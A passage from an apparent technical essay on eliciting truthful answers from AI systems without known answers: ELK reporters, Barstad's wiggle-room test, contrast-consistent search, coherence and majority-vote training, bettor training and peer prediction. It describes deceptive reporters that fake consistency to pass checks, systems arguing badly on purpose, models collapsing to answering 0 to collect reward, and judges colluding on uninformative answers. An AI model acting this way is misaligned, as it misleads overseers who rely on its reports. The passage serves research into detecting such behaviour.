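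This simple kind of human simulator answers each case separately, which might expose it. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, but the fake screen visibly tears in only one. The simulator's answer is "tampering" for the break-in with the tear and "no tampering" for the other. A person comparing the two answers might become suspicious, even without knowing what happened in the second case.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu also give a numerical example. A thief tries to take the diamond, and the vault stops him only 1% of the time. In another 1% of cases, tampering makes the footage look as if nothing happened. Some sequences of actions have a property X, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly, that raises the chance of tampering to 49%. The predictor's estimates reflect this, but people who see X don't know what it does.

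When X is present, the footage shows an untouched diamond about half of the time. A person watching it would think that either the vault stopped the thief or someone tampered with the camera, with equal probability. The person would rarely believe both, because either one explains the footage. The two reporters therefore give very different patterns of answers across many cases with X:

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
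|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Reports that the diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Reports both | 0.5% | under 1% |
| Would report both if the two were unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and a successful defence occur together surprisingly rarely. People have no reason to expect this in the real world, so a developer could penalise the pattern during training. To compute the penalty, the developer would run the reporter on many cases, record how often each combination of answers occurs, and have a person rate how plausible those frequencies are.

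If the developer picks the cases at random, a deceptive reporter has to consider a vast number of other situations before it answers any question. An honest reporter can look up each answer in the predictor, and its answers are consistent because they all describe the same world. Adding a penalty for computing time might then make honesty the best way to get a high score.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the counterexample of a reporter that makes its answers look consistent. It starts from what a person would conclude, searches for correlations that a person would find suspicious, and adjusts its answers to cancel them. The adjusted answers are still whatever people would find convincing, but they now pass the consistency checks.

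To make the right adjustments, this reporter needs information about where people's expectations are wrong, such as how often footage with X will look normal. It could get this by running the predictor many times, but that would take more computation than answering honestly. A model smaller than the predictor that captures a little more than people understand might be enough. Suppose a person's model of the world has size $N$, the smaller model has size $2N$, and the predictor has size $10^{12} N$. A million uses of the smaller model would take $2 \times 10^6 N$ units of work, a tiny fraction of the predictor's size. If an honest answer requires work in proportion to that size, deception takes less computation.

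A commenter on the report was unconvinced, arguing that if the model that needs less computation understands a situation well enough to correct people's mistakes, the reporter would save even more computation by giving that model's answer directly, and such a reporter might be good enough to use. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call their own argument far from conclusive and think that some consistency check could still give honesty a large advantage. But they suspect that a way to cheat always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. These arguments concern imagined systems, and the report contains no experiments.

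Christiano, Cotra and Xu were more excited about a vaguer idea, examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11 minutes. An honest reporter's answers fit this expectation because the predictor's model already connects the two facts, while a human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator looks for explanations that people would accept. A developer who could tell these reasons apart inside a network would no longer have to judge by the answers alone, but the three researchers did not know how to define a reason precisely enough to do this.

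### Arguing both sides

The checks so far compare answers that judges actually gave. Tor Økland Barstad, who has written a series of online posts about AI alignment, proposes comparing the arguments that AI systems *could* make. He wants to test the rule that scores arguments by finding out whether anyone could use it to prove opposite conclusions.

In his scheme, an AI writes its argument as a network of small steps. It gives each step's assumptions and conclusion in a format that lets software trace how the steps fit together. Another system predicts whether human reviewers would accept each step if they saw it without the rest of the argument. A scoring function combines these predictions into a score for the network. A high score is supposed to mean that people can trust the conclusion.

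To test the scoring function, Barstad would ask AI systems to build the best-scoring argument they can for a claim, and then the best-scoring argument they can for its negation. Let $s(c)$ be the highest score that any argument for claim $c$ can get, and let $t$ be the score at which people start to trust an argument. The function has what Barstad calls *wiggle-room* if, for some claim,

$$s(c) \ge t \quad \text{and} \quad s(\text{not } c) \ge t.$$

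If an argument that patch 12 is safe and an argument that it is unsafe both score above $t$, the company knows that a high score isn't enough reason to trust an argument, even without finding out whether the patch is safe. Keeping notes would help a system avoid detection under an ordinary contradiction penalty, but not here, because the system earns its points by making each argument as strong as possible.

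John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that a scoring function can avoid rewarding contradictory conclusions and still reward false ones. Barstad agreed, calling low wiggle-room a "necessary but not sufficient" condition. A function that gives zero to every argument against a patch has no wiggle-room on whether the patch is safe, but every flaw will get through. If the systems can't build a high-scoring argument for either side, the company learns even less, because the function may be too strict to support any conclusion.

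Barstad's answer is to restrict the scoring function so that favouring particular conclusions becomes difficult. Other AI systems would write the candidate functions, subject to rules that people set:

- **Short code.** A function has a tight limit on its length and computing time, which leaves no space for a list of favoured conclusions or for reasoning its way towards one. The systems that predict human reviews are separate and don't count towards the limit.
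- **Few questions.** The function can use predicted answers to only a small number of general questions about each step, perhaps 40. "Is it clear how to interpret this statement?" might be on the list, but "Does this argument conclude that the patch is unsafe?" would not.
- **Hidden conclusions.** The part of the function that scores individual steps doesn't see the whole network, and the part that scores the network doesn't see what the steps say. Ideally, no AI could tell from either part's input which conclusion the argument supports.

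He then applies the test again one level up. AI systems look for two scoring functions that obey the rules and have no wiggle-room, but support opposite conclusions. If they succeed, the rules are too loose. He would also check whether high-scoring arguments correctly predict the results of safe experiments and the behaviour of computer programs. This check again relies on known answers.

These rules rely on the idea that exceptions make a scoring function longer. Barstad compares a dishonest scoring function to a bowl that holds water except on Sunday afternoons, which is harder to make than an ordinary bowl. This is plausible if someone has to add a lie to an otherwise sound function, but much less reassuring if the human reviewers are systematically wrong. Suppose nearly all of them believe that an encryption routine is secure when it isn't. An argument that relies on the routine will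 score well, while an argument that exposes the flaw contains a step that reviewers reject. A short, general function that isn't given the conclusion will then give the false one a higher score, and so may every other function that the rules permit. The test would detect this only if other steps that reviewers accept lead to the opposite conclusion, or if one of the known answers depends on the routine. Wentworth raised a similar worry when he asked why the restrictions would help if the people who set them don't understand what they are doing.

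Barstad gives reasons for his main assumptions but no experimental tests of them. He assumes that important claims can be broken into steps that a person can judge, and is cautiously optimistic about this. He also assumes that the scoring functions that do best under his rules will be those that identify when people judge well. The search for wiggle-room also works only if the AI systems try equally hard to argue both sides. A system that deliberately argued badly for one side would make an unreliable scoring function look sound. Barstad raises the question of how to ensure that systems always try their best, but leaves it open.

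Barstad also needs accurate predictions of how people would review arguments written by AI systems far more capable than the reviewers. The obvious way to check these predictions is to show people the arguments, but he wants to show as few as possible in case the systems use them to manipulate readers. The predictions would therefore be hardest to check for the arguments where he most needs them.

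## What happens when models are trained to be consistent

Barstad's scheme is still a proposal, but since 2022 researchers have trained language models to meet simpler kinds of consistency. Several of these methods made models more accurate, even though a penalty for contradictions can't by itself favour true answers. This is probably because the model has already been trained on a large amount of text, and the consistent answers it reaches most easily are often true. Whether those answers are true depends on what the model had learned beforehand and what its developers added.

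### A probe for truth

Collin Burns and co-authors introduced *contrast-consistent search* in 2022. The method leaves the language model unchanged and trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). For each question, the researchers write two versions, such as "Is patch 12 safe? Yes" and "Is patch 12 safe? No", and record the activations for both. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from the first and the average of all the "No" activations from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

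$$\bigl(p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises contradiction and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 100%. The second term penalises indecision. A probe that answers 50% to everything never contradicts itself but has a loss of 0.25 per question. The formula uses no known answers. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers, and they stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly.

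Swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe sorts answers into two groups without indicating which group is true. Burns and co-authors scored each probe using whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the groups was more accurate, which requires known answers. They pointed out that questions combining two statements could in principle identify the true group, just as such questions exposed the judge that reversed every answer.

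Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors showed in 2023 that reversal is only one of many problems. Let $h(q)$ be any yes-or-no property of a question $q$, written as 1 or 0, such as whether the programmer's name starts with a vowel. If a probe reports $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$, the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0. Both terms are therefore 0, so the probe gets a perfect score without any information about the patch.

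The proof allows any probe, but a real probe can pick up only properties that the activations represent simply, and truth might be one of the few. Farquhar and co-authors therefore tested real probes with distractions. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each question, the probe often learned to sort questions by that word. When film reviews came with the opinion of a character called Alice, it often learned her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The probe tended to find whatever property stood out most in the activations. For a company reviewing patches, that property might be what its engineers would say.

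### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a target that draws more directly on what a model knows. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with a set of examples that have no labels, such as solutions to maths problems that may be right or wrong. It looks for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score

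$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) \;-\; \text{number of contradictions},$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$, $P$ is the pretrained model's probability and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Developers then fine-tune the model on the labels it has chosen.

To compute the first part, the method shows the model all the other examples with their labels and measures the probability the model assigns to the missing label. If the labels follow a concept that the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness, the other examples help it predict the missing label. But the labels are also easy to predict if every solution is labelled "true". The count of contradictions rules this out, because two solutions to the same problem with different final answers can't both be right.

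The same rule works against reversed labels when a problem has several different wrong answers, because reversing the labels would mark all of those answers as true. It doesn't help when the task is to compare two texts, because reversing every comparison creates no conflict between the labels. In that case, only the model's understanding of the task favours the correct labels over the reversed ones.

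With more than a thousand examples, nobody can try every set of labels, so the method searches step by step. It typically starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely, repairs any contradictions this causes and computes the new score. It keeps any change that raises $U$, and keeps a change that lowers $U$ by $d$ with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls over time. When $U$ falls by 1, it keeps the change 90% of the time at a temperature of 10 and 37% of the time at a temperature of 1. Accepting some losses early helps the search escape from poor sets of labels, where it often got stuck when it started from the model's own unaided answers to every example.

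Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 models, which are now old. On maths solutions and on claims that involve common misconceptions, training on the model's own labels worked as well as training on the correct ones. They also tested it on judging which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless, where the correct label was the majority view of four people. There, training on the model's own labels worked better than training on labels from single annotators. These results looked so good that Wen and colleagues suspected the true labels had leaked, so they deleted them from the files and reran the search.

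Another task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people gave perfectly consistent answers but were right only 60% of the time, much like judge B. The model was right 80% of the time using its own labels, the same as when it used correct labels.

The researchers also used the method to train a reward model, which scores another model's replies during training. They then used this reward model to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the resulting assistant scored as well as one trained with professional human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. These scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, not from checking replies against known answers.

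Wen and colleagues then designed a task that the method could not do. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used the method to label which of two poems that person would choose. The labels were no more accurate than guesses, because nothing the model had learned about good poems would reveal that preference. The results also depended on model size. On common misconceptions, the method fell somewhat short of correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter model and matched them with a 70-billion-parameter one.

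Unlike Farquhar and co-authors' tests, none of these tasks included a feature more prominent than truth. When labelling code as safe or unsafe, for example, a model might represent tidiness more clearly than safety. Labels based on tidiness would then predict one another better than the true labels would, and the search could select the tidiness labels instead.

### The pretrained model as a guide

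*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses learning theory to explain when this kind of training should work. It defines the *coherence* of a complete list of answers as the log probability that a pretrained model gives the whole list, predicting each answer from the ones before it. Internal Coherence Maximization optimises a closely related quantity. A list without contradictions can still have low coherence, because the model gives some consistent lists far higher probability than others.

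Suppose the company has $N$ known answers, drawn at random, and wants a list that will also be right about everything else. Many lists fit the known answers, and a standard remedy is to favour those that seemed probable beforehand. If the prior probability of a list is $P$, Qiu and colleagues subtract a penalty of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log_2(1/P) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

from its accuracy on the known answers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the list's accuracy on all questions is no lower than the result. Take 1,000 known answers, $\delta = 5\%$ and a list that is right about 95% of them. If its prior probability is $2^{-20}$, its overall accuracy is at least 80%. If its prior probability is $2^{-100}$, the guarantee falls to 63%.

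Qiu and colleagues prove that, among priors used in this way, the one closest to the process that generates the true answers gives the best worst-case guarantee. They regard the pretrained model as the best available approximation of that process. The theory therefore requires the model to be a good guide already. If the model shares a popular misconception, the true list will have a low prior probability, and the penalty will push training away from that list.

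The guarantee also requires known answers. The penalty grows without limit as $N$ approaches zero. Qiu and colleagues can only conjecture about when training on coherence alone would lead to the same result. They describe their experiments as preliminary and did not compare their penalty directly with other kinds.

### Rewarding the most common answer

A simpler target is for a model to give the same answer each time it is asked the same question. In *majority-vote training*, the model answers a question perhaps 16 times, and the developer treats the most common final answer as correct. The developer then rewards every response that gives this answer, which makes such responses more likely in future. If a model is right in 7 of 16 attempts and its wrong answers are all different, the most common answer is the correct one, and training raises the model's accuracy.

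Sheikh Shafayat and co-authors found in 2025 that training models to be consistent could at first rival training on correct answers. With longer training, the models learned to agree on wrong answers, and their accuracy collapsed.

The easiest way for a model to be consistent is to give the same answer whatever the question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, remarked that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every maths problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw this happen when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on science problems with majority-vote rewards. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 training steps. At step 846, it correctly worked out that one problem called for 68.4 grams of sucrose and derived the right formula for the top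 speed of a wheel in another, but gave 0 as its final answer to both. All its attempts gave the same answer, so each earned the full reward.

Training does little to move a model out of this state. The algorithm compares the reward for each response with the group average, and when every response earns 1, none is better than average, so the votes provide no training signal.

Zhang and colleagues proposed rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer. They collect the different final answers from a model's attempts, then check which of them the model gives the highest probability after each step of an attempt. An attempt gets a higher reward if its steps consistently favour its own final answer. A response that works out 68.4 and then writes 0 would probably score badly, as long as other attempts still end in 68.4. Once every attempt ends in 0, every step counts as support for 0 because there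 is no other answer to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus for less predictable reasoning, partly to keep the attempts from becoming so alike. In their tests, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on a set of maths problems, compared with 51.8% after training on correct answers.

Rahman and colleagues found that only models with specialised training in maths kept their gains from majority voting. Rewarding a model's confidence instead of the agreement among its answers led to collapse in every case. To prepare a Llama model that had failed, they trained it on about 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, and then on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. After that, majority-vote training improved it considerably. The preparation did not work when they removed the reasoning from the same problems. They had kept only examples with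 correct final answers, so known answers had already shaped the model before the supposedly unsupervised stage began.

### When wrong votes do no harm

Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer can help, even though that answer is often wrong and rewarding it should reinforce the error. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. The training algorithm works out how each question's rewards would change the model, then adds up the changes for a whole batch of questions. They measured that a question's own rewards caused less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. Rewarding a wrong answer to one question therefore does little damage by itself, and the overall harm depends on whether the effects of many such rewards add up.

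Wilson and colleagues found that the effects of correct rewards share a direction, while those of wrong votes mostly don't. If we picture each effect as an arrow, a hundred arrows of equal length add up to one a hundred times as long when they all point the same way, but only about ten times as long when their directions are unrelated. As a batch gets larger, the useful part of the total therefore grows much faster than the errors.

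Random mistakes show this most simply. Suppose a scorer reverses each reward $r$, which is 0 or 1, with probability $\varepsilon$. The average reward is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r.$$

The algorithm subtracts the group average, which removes the first $\varepsilon$ and leaves the correct reward multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. If the scorer reverses 30% of the rewards, the expected change to the model is 40% as large as it should be, but in the right direction.

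Wilson and colleagues compared this with mistakes that follow a rule. They reversed the rewards for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the cosine between the expected change to a small model and the change that correct rewards would produce. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they point in opposing directions. (The estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.)

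| Source of the rewards | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, reversed at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct answers, reversed by the length rule | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct answers, reversed by the length rule | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

A company could apply the same test to a judge's verdicts on patches. If 20% of the verdicts are wrong for unrelated reasons, a model trained on them may still learn to recognise flaws, but if they are wrong because the judge always misses the same type of flaw, the model will learn to miss it too. The errors from answering 0 to everything also follow a single rule, which may be why they did so much harm.

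Even in these favourable conditions, training with majority votes improved accuracy less than training with correct answers. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model both ways for 20 steps and tested it on 500 new maths problems, taking the most common of 64 answers to each. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with correct answers. The errors also built up slightly faster from step to step than unrelated errors would. The training was far too short to show whether they would eventually cause the kind of collapse Rahman and colleagues saw.

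Wilson and colleagues expect wrong votes to do more harm when a model sees the same questions repeatedly. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied this with ten-option multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as locked in once the model gave one option a probability of 95%. The model did not change its answer to any of the 1,792 locked-in questions that they continued to train on.

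Suppose two options start out almost equally likely. At each step the model gives a few answers, perhaps eight, and luck largely determines which option wins the vote. The reward makes the winner more likely, so it has a better chance in the next vote. A small early lead soon becomes decisive. Let $g$ be the initial gap between the leader and the runner-up, measured as the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. In the simplest version of Hwang and colleagues' model, the runner-up wins with probability approximately

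$$\Pr\!\left(Z > \frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $\eta$ is the size of the training steps and $\sigma$ measures the randomness of the votes. If the options start level, each has a 50% chance. The correct answer does not appear in the formula. It has an advantage only if the model already favours it.

In a real network, making one option more likely also changes the others, and this effect can decide which option wins when two are almost equally likely. Hwang and colleagues measured the effect before training and used it to forecast the winning option. Their forecasts had Brier losses 0.06 to 0.08 lower than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual results. The smallest Qwen model ranked a wrong option first and the right one second on 113 of the 500 questions. A developer could use such forecasts to find questions where the winner is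 not yet settled, and use a limited supply of known answers on those. So far, the method handles only single-letter answers without written reasoning.

### Training against a bettor

Majority voting compares only answers to the same question, so it misses most kinds of contradiction. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained models against a bettor that looks for contradictions between answers to different questions. The single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

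Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training can itself create contradictions. Suppose half of the texts a model learns from come from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and each author has a recognisable style. If the author who asserts the claim wrote 80% of the texts in the first style and 20% of those in the second, a model that predicts text perfectly will assign the claim a probability of 80% or 20% depending on how the question is phrased. More text of the same kind would not remove the difference.

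In the first training experiment, the model learned from facts whose truth Dragonevskiy knew. Half of the runs added a penalty equal to the bettor's guaranteed profit. For a statement with probability $p$ and its negation with probability $q$, the penalty is $|p+q-1|/2$. The bettor could also profit when the model answered the same question differently in two formats. A second experiment added a calibration term, the Brier loss on any statement in the bets that was known to be true or false. The table shows averages on new questions.

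| Training | Runs | Guaranteed profit from negations | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on chained comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.237 | 55% | 72% |
| Known facts | 4 | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| Known facts and bettor | 4 | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Known facts, bettor and Brier loss | 10 | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

The bettor cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold, but the third row averages four runs with different results. Two became consistent and stayed accurate or nearly so. The other two did no better than chance on chained comparisons, such as working out who is oldest from a series of pairs. Dragonevskiy found that the model in such runs either answered 50% to everything or gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but no longer matched the facts. Both failures appeared even though the training also rewarded correct answers to some questions.

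With the Brier loss, eight of ten runs met the test for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. This suggests that the calibration term fixed the problem, but the second experiment also differed in other ways. Every 200 steps, Dragonevskiy tested the model on held-out known facts and contradictions, and kept the best version. The main runs also used a weaker contradiction penalty. Four further runs with the original penalty stayed accurate, so weakening it wasn't essential. But all the runs used the selection step, so some could have done well because the version kept was from before the model collapsed.

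The Brier loss alone reduced the profit from negations from 0.282 to 0.118, but it didn't make the model's answers in the two formats agree any better. Adding the bettor reduced the profit from differences between formats by about two thirds.

The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, was less stable. One of its four runs collapsed, but none of the four later runs with adjusted settings did. Even before this training, the model almost never contradicted itself on many types of question, largely because it was close to certain about nearly everything. A developer who checked only for contradictions would have mistaken this for good judgement.

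All of this training used pairs of statements. The UK AI Security Institute lists it as an open question whether making a model consistent on small sets of questions makes it consistent overall. Answers can be consistent on small sets and still inconsistent overall, as with the three patches that supposedly all differed from one another. In the linearity test, though, randomly checking three answers at a time is enough to establish consistency almost everywhere. Dragonevskiy's results are mixed. Training on pairs reduced the profit from contradictions among three comparisons from 0.0036 to 0.0015, but in the first experiment it left the profit from questions about two statements both being true at about 0.07, the same as in the untrained model. Whether consistency carries over probably depends on how closely the larger sets of questions resemble the small ones.

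### What each method took from outside

To reach true answers, these methods all relied on the model's existing knowledge as well as consistency. Most also used information that people supplied, sometimes in places that are easy to overlook.

| Method | What the model had to know or represent already | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | Truth, as one of the most prominent properties in its activations | Pairs of opposite answers, and which of the two groups was true |
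| Internal Coherence Maximization | The concept behind the task | A description of the task, and rules about which labels conflict |
| Majority-vote training | The right answer, more often than any single wrong one, on enough questions | The questions and, for the repaired Llama model, correct worked solutions |
| Training against a bettor | Enough about the subject to extend the known facts to new ones | Known facts, logical relations between statements, and a choice between saved versions |

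Majority-vote training also needs known answers so that the developer can tell when to stop. When a model starts answering 0 to everything, its reward stays high while its accuracy falls, so watching the reward alone isn't enough. The developer has to set aside some questions with known answers and end the training when accuracy on them drops. This works only if the model starts failing on those questions at about the same time as on the ones nobody can check.

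## Paying judges for agreement with other judges

When nobody will ever learn whether a patch is safe, the company can compare a judge's report with that of another judge who examined the same patch, instead of with the missing outcome. If the other judge read the code and reported honestly, reading the code helps to predict that report, so a judge who is paid for good predictions has a reason to read it. This assumes that the two judges can't agree on their answers beforehand, that neither cares which patches get installed, and that little besides the safety of the patch influences both reports.

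The simplest such scheme is *output agreement*, which awards a judge one point if the other judge gives the same answer. The ESP Game, an online game from 2004, used it to label images by rewarding two players for typing the same word.

Suppose 80 of the 100 patches are safe and each judge is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two honest judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. If both always say "safe" without reading the patches, they agree 100% of the time.

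Always saying "safe" is an *equilibrium*, because neither judge gains by changing its behaviour alone. It is also *uninformative*, because the answers reveal nothing about the patches. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) note in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that every scheme of this kind has uninformative equilibria. A judge gains nothing by basing its report on the code if no other judge does.

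Honesty is an equilibrium here too. A judge that finds a flaw expects an honest colleague to report one 65% of the time, so its best answer is "unsafe". But suppose only 5 of the 100 patches have a flaw. A judge's finding is then more likely to be a false alarm, and the judge expects its colleague to say "unsafe" only 36% of the time. Its best answer is now "safe", even though it found a flaw.

### Predicting the other judge

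Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser solved the problem of the concealed flaw in 2005, with the method that gave peer prediction its name. The scorer turns each judge's report into a forecast of the other judge's report and applies a proper scoring rule to the forecast. If $s_i$ is what judge $i$ found, $r_i$ is what it reports and $R$ is a proper rule, judge $i$ receives

$$R\bigl(\Pr(r_j \mid s_i = r_i),\; r_j\bigr).$$

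In the batch with five flawed patches, the scorer treats "unsafe" as a 36% forecast that the other judge will say "unsafe", and "safe" as a 10% forecast. A judge that found a flaw also puts the probability at 36%, so the honest report has the highest expected score. Honesty is now an equilibrium no matter how rare flaws are.

Honesty still isn't the best-paid equilibrium. If the company pays one minus the Brier loss, honest judges earn an average of 0.89 per patch, while two judges that always say "safe" earn 0.99. The scorer also has to know how common flaws are and how often judges err, which the company doesn't. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a later version in which honesty pays better than any other equilibrium, but it requires the same knowledge. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) lists two ways around this requirement: asking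 the judges for the missing information or giving each judge many similar questions.

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* of 2004 asks the judges. Each one gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. Let $\bar x_k$ be the share of judges that give answer $k$, and let $\bar y_k$ be the geometric mean of their predictions for that share. A judge that gives answer $k$ and predicts shares $y_1, y_2, \dots$ scores

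$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} \;+\; \alpha \sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

The sum scores the judge's predictions with the logarithmic rule, weighted by $\alpha$. The other term rewards answers that are more common than the judges predicted.

Suppose a large number of judges examine one patch for subtle flaws. They notice such a flaw 40% of the time and raise a false alarm about 5% of safe patches, and 20% of patches have a flaw. A judge that notices a flaw predicts that 28% of the others will say "unsafe", and a judge that doesn't predicts 10%. If the patch does have a flaw and everyone is honest, the result is:

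| Answer | Share of judges | Average prediction | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 40% | 15.0% | 0.98 |
| "Safe" | 60% | 82.3% | −0.32 |

The minority that says "unsafe" is right and earns more. A judge that has noticed a flaw can't be sure the flaw is real, because one in three such reports is a false alarm. Allowing for that, the judge expects to earn 0.41 for saying "unsafe" and −0.19 for saying "safe". Under output agreement it would have said "safe", because it expects only 28% of the others to say "unsafe".

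The scorer doesn't need to know how common flaws are, but the judges must all start from the same view of it. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) states that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, but the proof requires the number of judges to grow without limit. A later version by Jens Witkowski and David Parkes works with small groups, but lets judges earn the maximum by all giving the same answer. Both versions ask people to predict percentages, which many do badly.

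### Subtracting blind agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own method uses many similar questions. Two judges both examine patch $k$. The first also examines a patch $l$ that the second doesn't see, and the second examines a patch $m$ that the first doesn't see. For patch $k$, each judge receives

$$\mathbf 1[r_1^k = r_2^k] \;-\; \mathbf 1[r_1^l = r_2^m],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Answers about two different patches can match only by coincidence, so the second term removes the agreement that the judges would reach without looking at the code. The judges must not know which patches the scorer will use for which term.

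In the original batch, with 80 safe patches, an honest judge says "safe" 74% of the time. Two honest judges therefore give matching answers about different patches $0.74^2 + 0.26^2 = 61.5\%$ of the time, and each earns an average of

$$0.82 - 0.615 \approx 0.205.$$

Two judges that always say "safe" earn $1 - 1 = 0$. Two judges that each toss a coin also earn 0 on average, even if the coins land on "safe" 80% of the time.

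The subtraction also rewards judges for reporting flaws when flaws are rare. With five flawed patches, judges say "unsafe" 14% of the time. A judge that has found a flaw raises its estimate of the chance that its colleague will say "unsafe" from 14% to 36%, so "unsafe" earns it 0.22 on average and "safe" earns −0.22. But the average payment to honest judges falls to 0.06, so the company has to scale up the payments to make reading the code worthwhile.

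Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for every judge to work carefully and report honestly, and that no equilibrium pays more. Judges would earn just as much if they all reversed their answers, but they have no reason to organise this. The scorer doesn't need to know how accurate each judge is or how common flaws are. The proof assumes that every judge does better than a coin toss when it makes an effort, and that judges can't tell the patches apart before examining them.

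Problems appear when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose judges grade patches as safe, minor flaw or serious flaw, and often disagree about whether a flaw is serious. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, analyse such cases with a table of numbers

$$\Delta_{ij} = \Pr(s_1 = i,\, s_2 = j) - \Pr(s_1 = i)\Pr(s_2 = j).$$

An entry is positive if one judge's finding $i$ makes the other's finding $j$ more likely than usual. Here is an invented example:

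| | Safe | Minor | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.12 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Minor | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Serious | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, honest judges earn the sum of the diagonal entries, $0.12 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.20$. If the judges instead call every flaw serious, their reports also match when they disagree about whether a flaw is serious, so they earn 0.24.

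Shnayder and colleagues' *correlated agreement* removes this temptation by treating two answers as a match whenever their entry in the table is positive. Honest judges then earn the sum of all the positive entries, which is 0.24 here. Judges can't earn more with any joint strategy, because their strategy only affects which entries are counted, and when they answer honestly, every positive entry is already counted and no negative one is. If either judge ignores the code, the expected payment is zero, because every row and column of the table adds up to zero.

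No equilibrium therefore pays more than honesty, but here another pays the same. The rows for minor and serious flaws have the same signs, so calling every flaw serious also earns 0.24, and judges have no reason to distinguish the two. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the condition for honesty to be strictly the best reply to an honest colleague is that no two rows and no two columns have identical signs. A five-point scale meets this condition if each grade is positively correlated only with itself and its neighbours, because every row then has a different pattern of signs.

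The scorer needs only the signs. Given enough patches, it can estimate them from half of the reports and then score the other half. Shnayder and colleagues estimated such tables from 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other's work on 104 questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment would have made honesty the best strategy for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with four or five. The tables for about half of all the questions met correlated agreement's condition of no identical rows or columns.

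### What the judges have in common

All these results assume that a judge either reports what it found out about safety or reports nothing useful. But a judge could report something else, such as whether a patch is long. Suppose half of the patches are long, and length has nothing to do with safety. If both judges call long patches "unsafe" and short ones "safe", they always agree on the same patch. Their answers about different patches match half the time, so under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment they earn $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ without reading any code, more than the 0.205 they would earn for honesty.

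Why this happens is easier to see if we split the expected payment into two parts. Let $\pi$ be the share of patches that are safe, and let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the two judges' truth-tracking scores. Let $c$ be the covariance of their answers among patches with the same real status, averaged over safe and flawed patches. It measures how far the answers still vary together once the truth is fixed. Then

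$$\text{expected payment} = 2\pi(1-\pi)\,T_1 T_2 + 2c.$$

The first part comes from the truth and the second from everything else the judges share.

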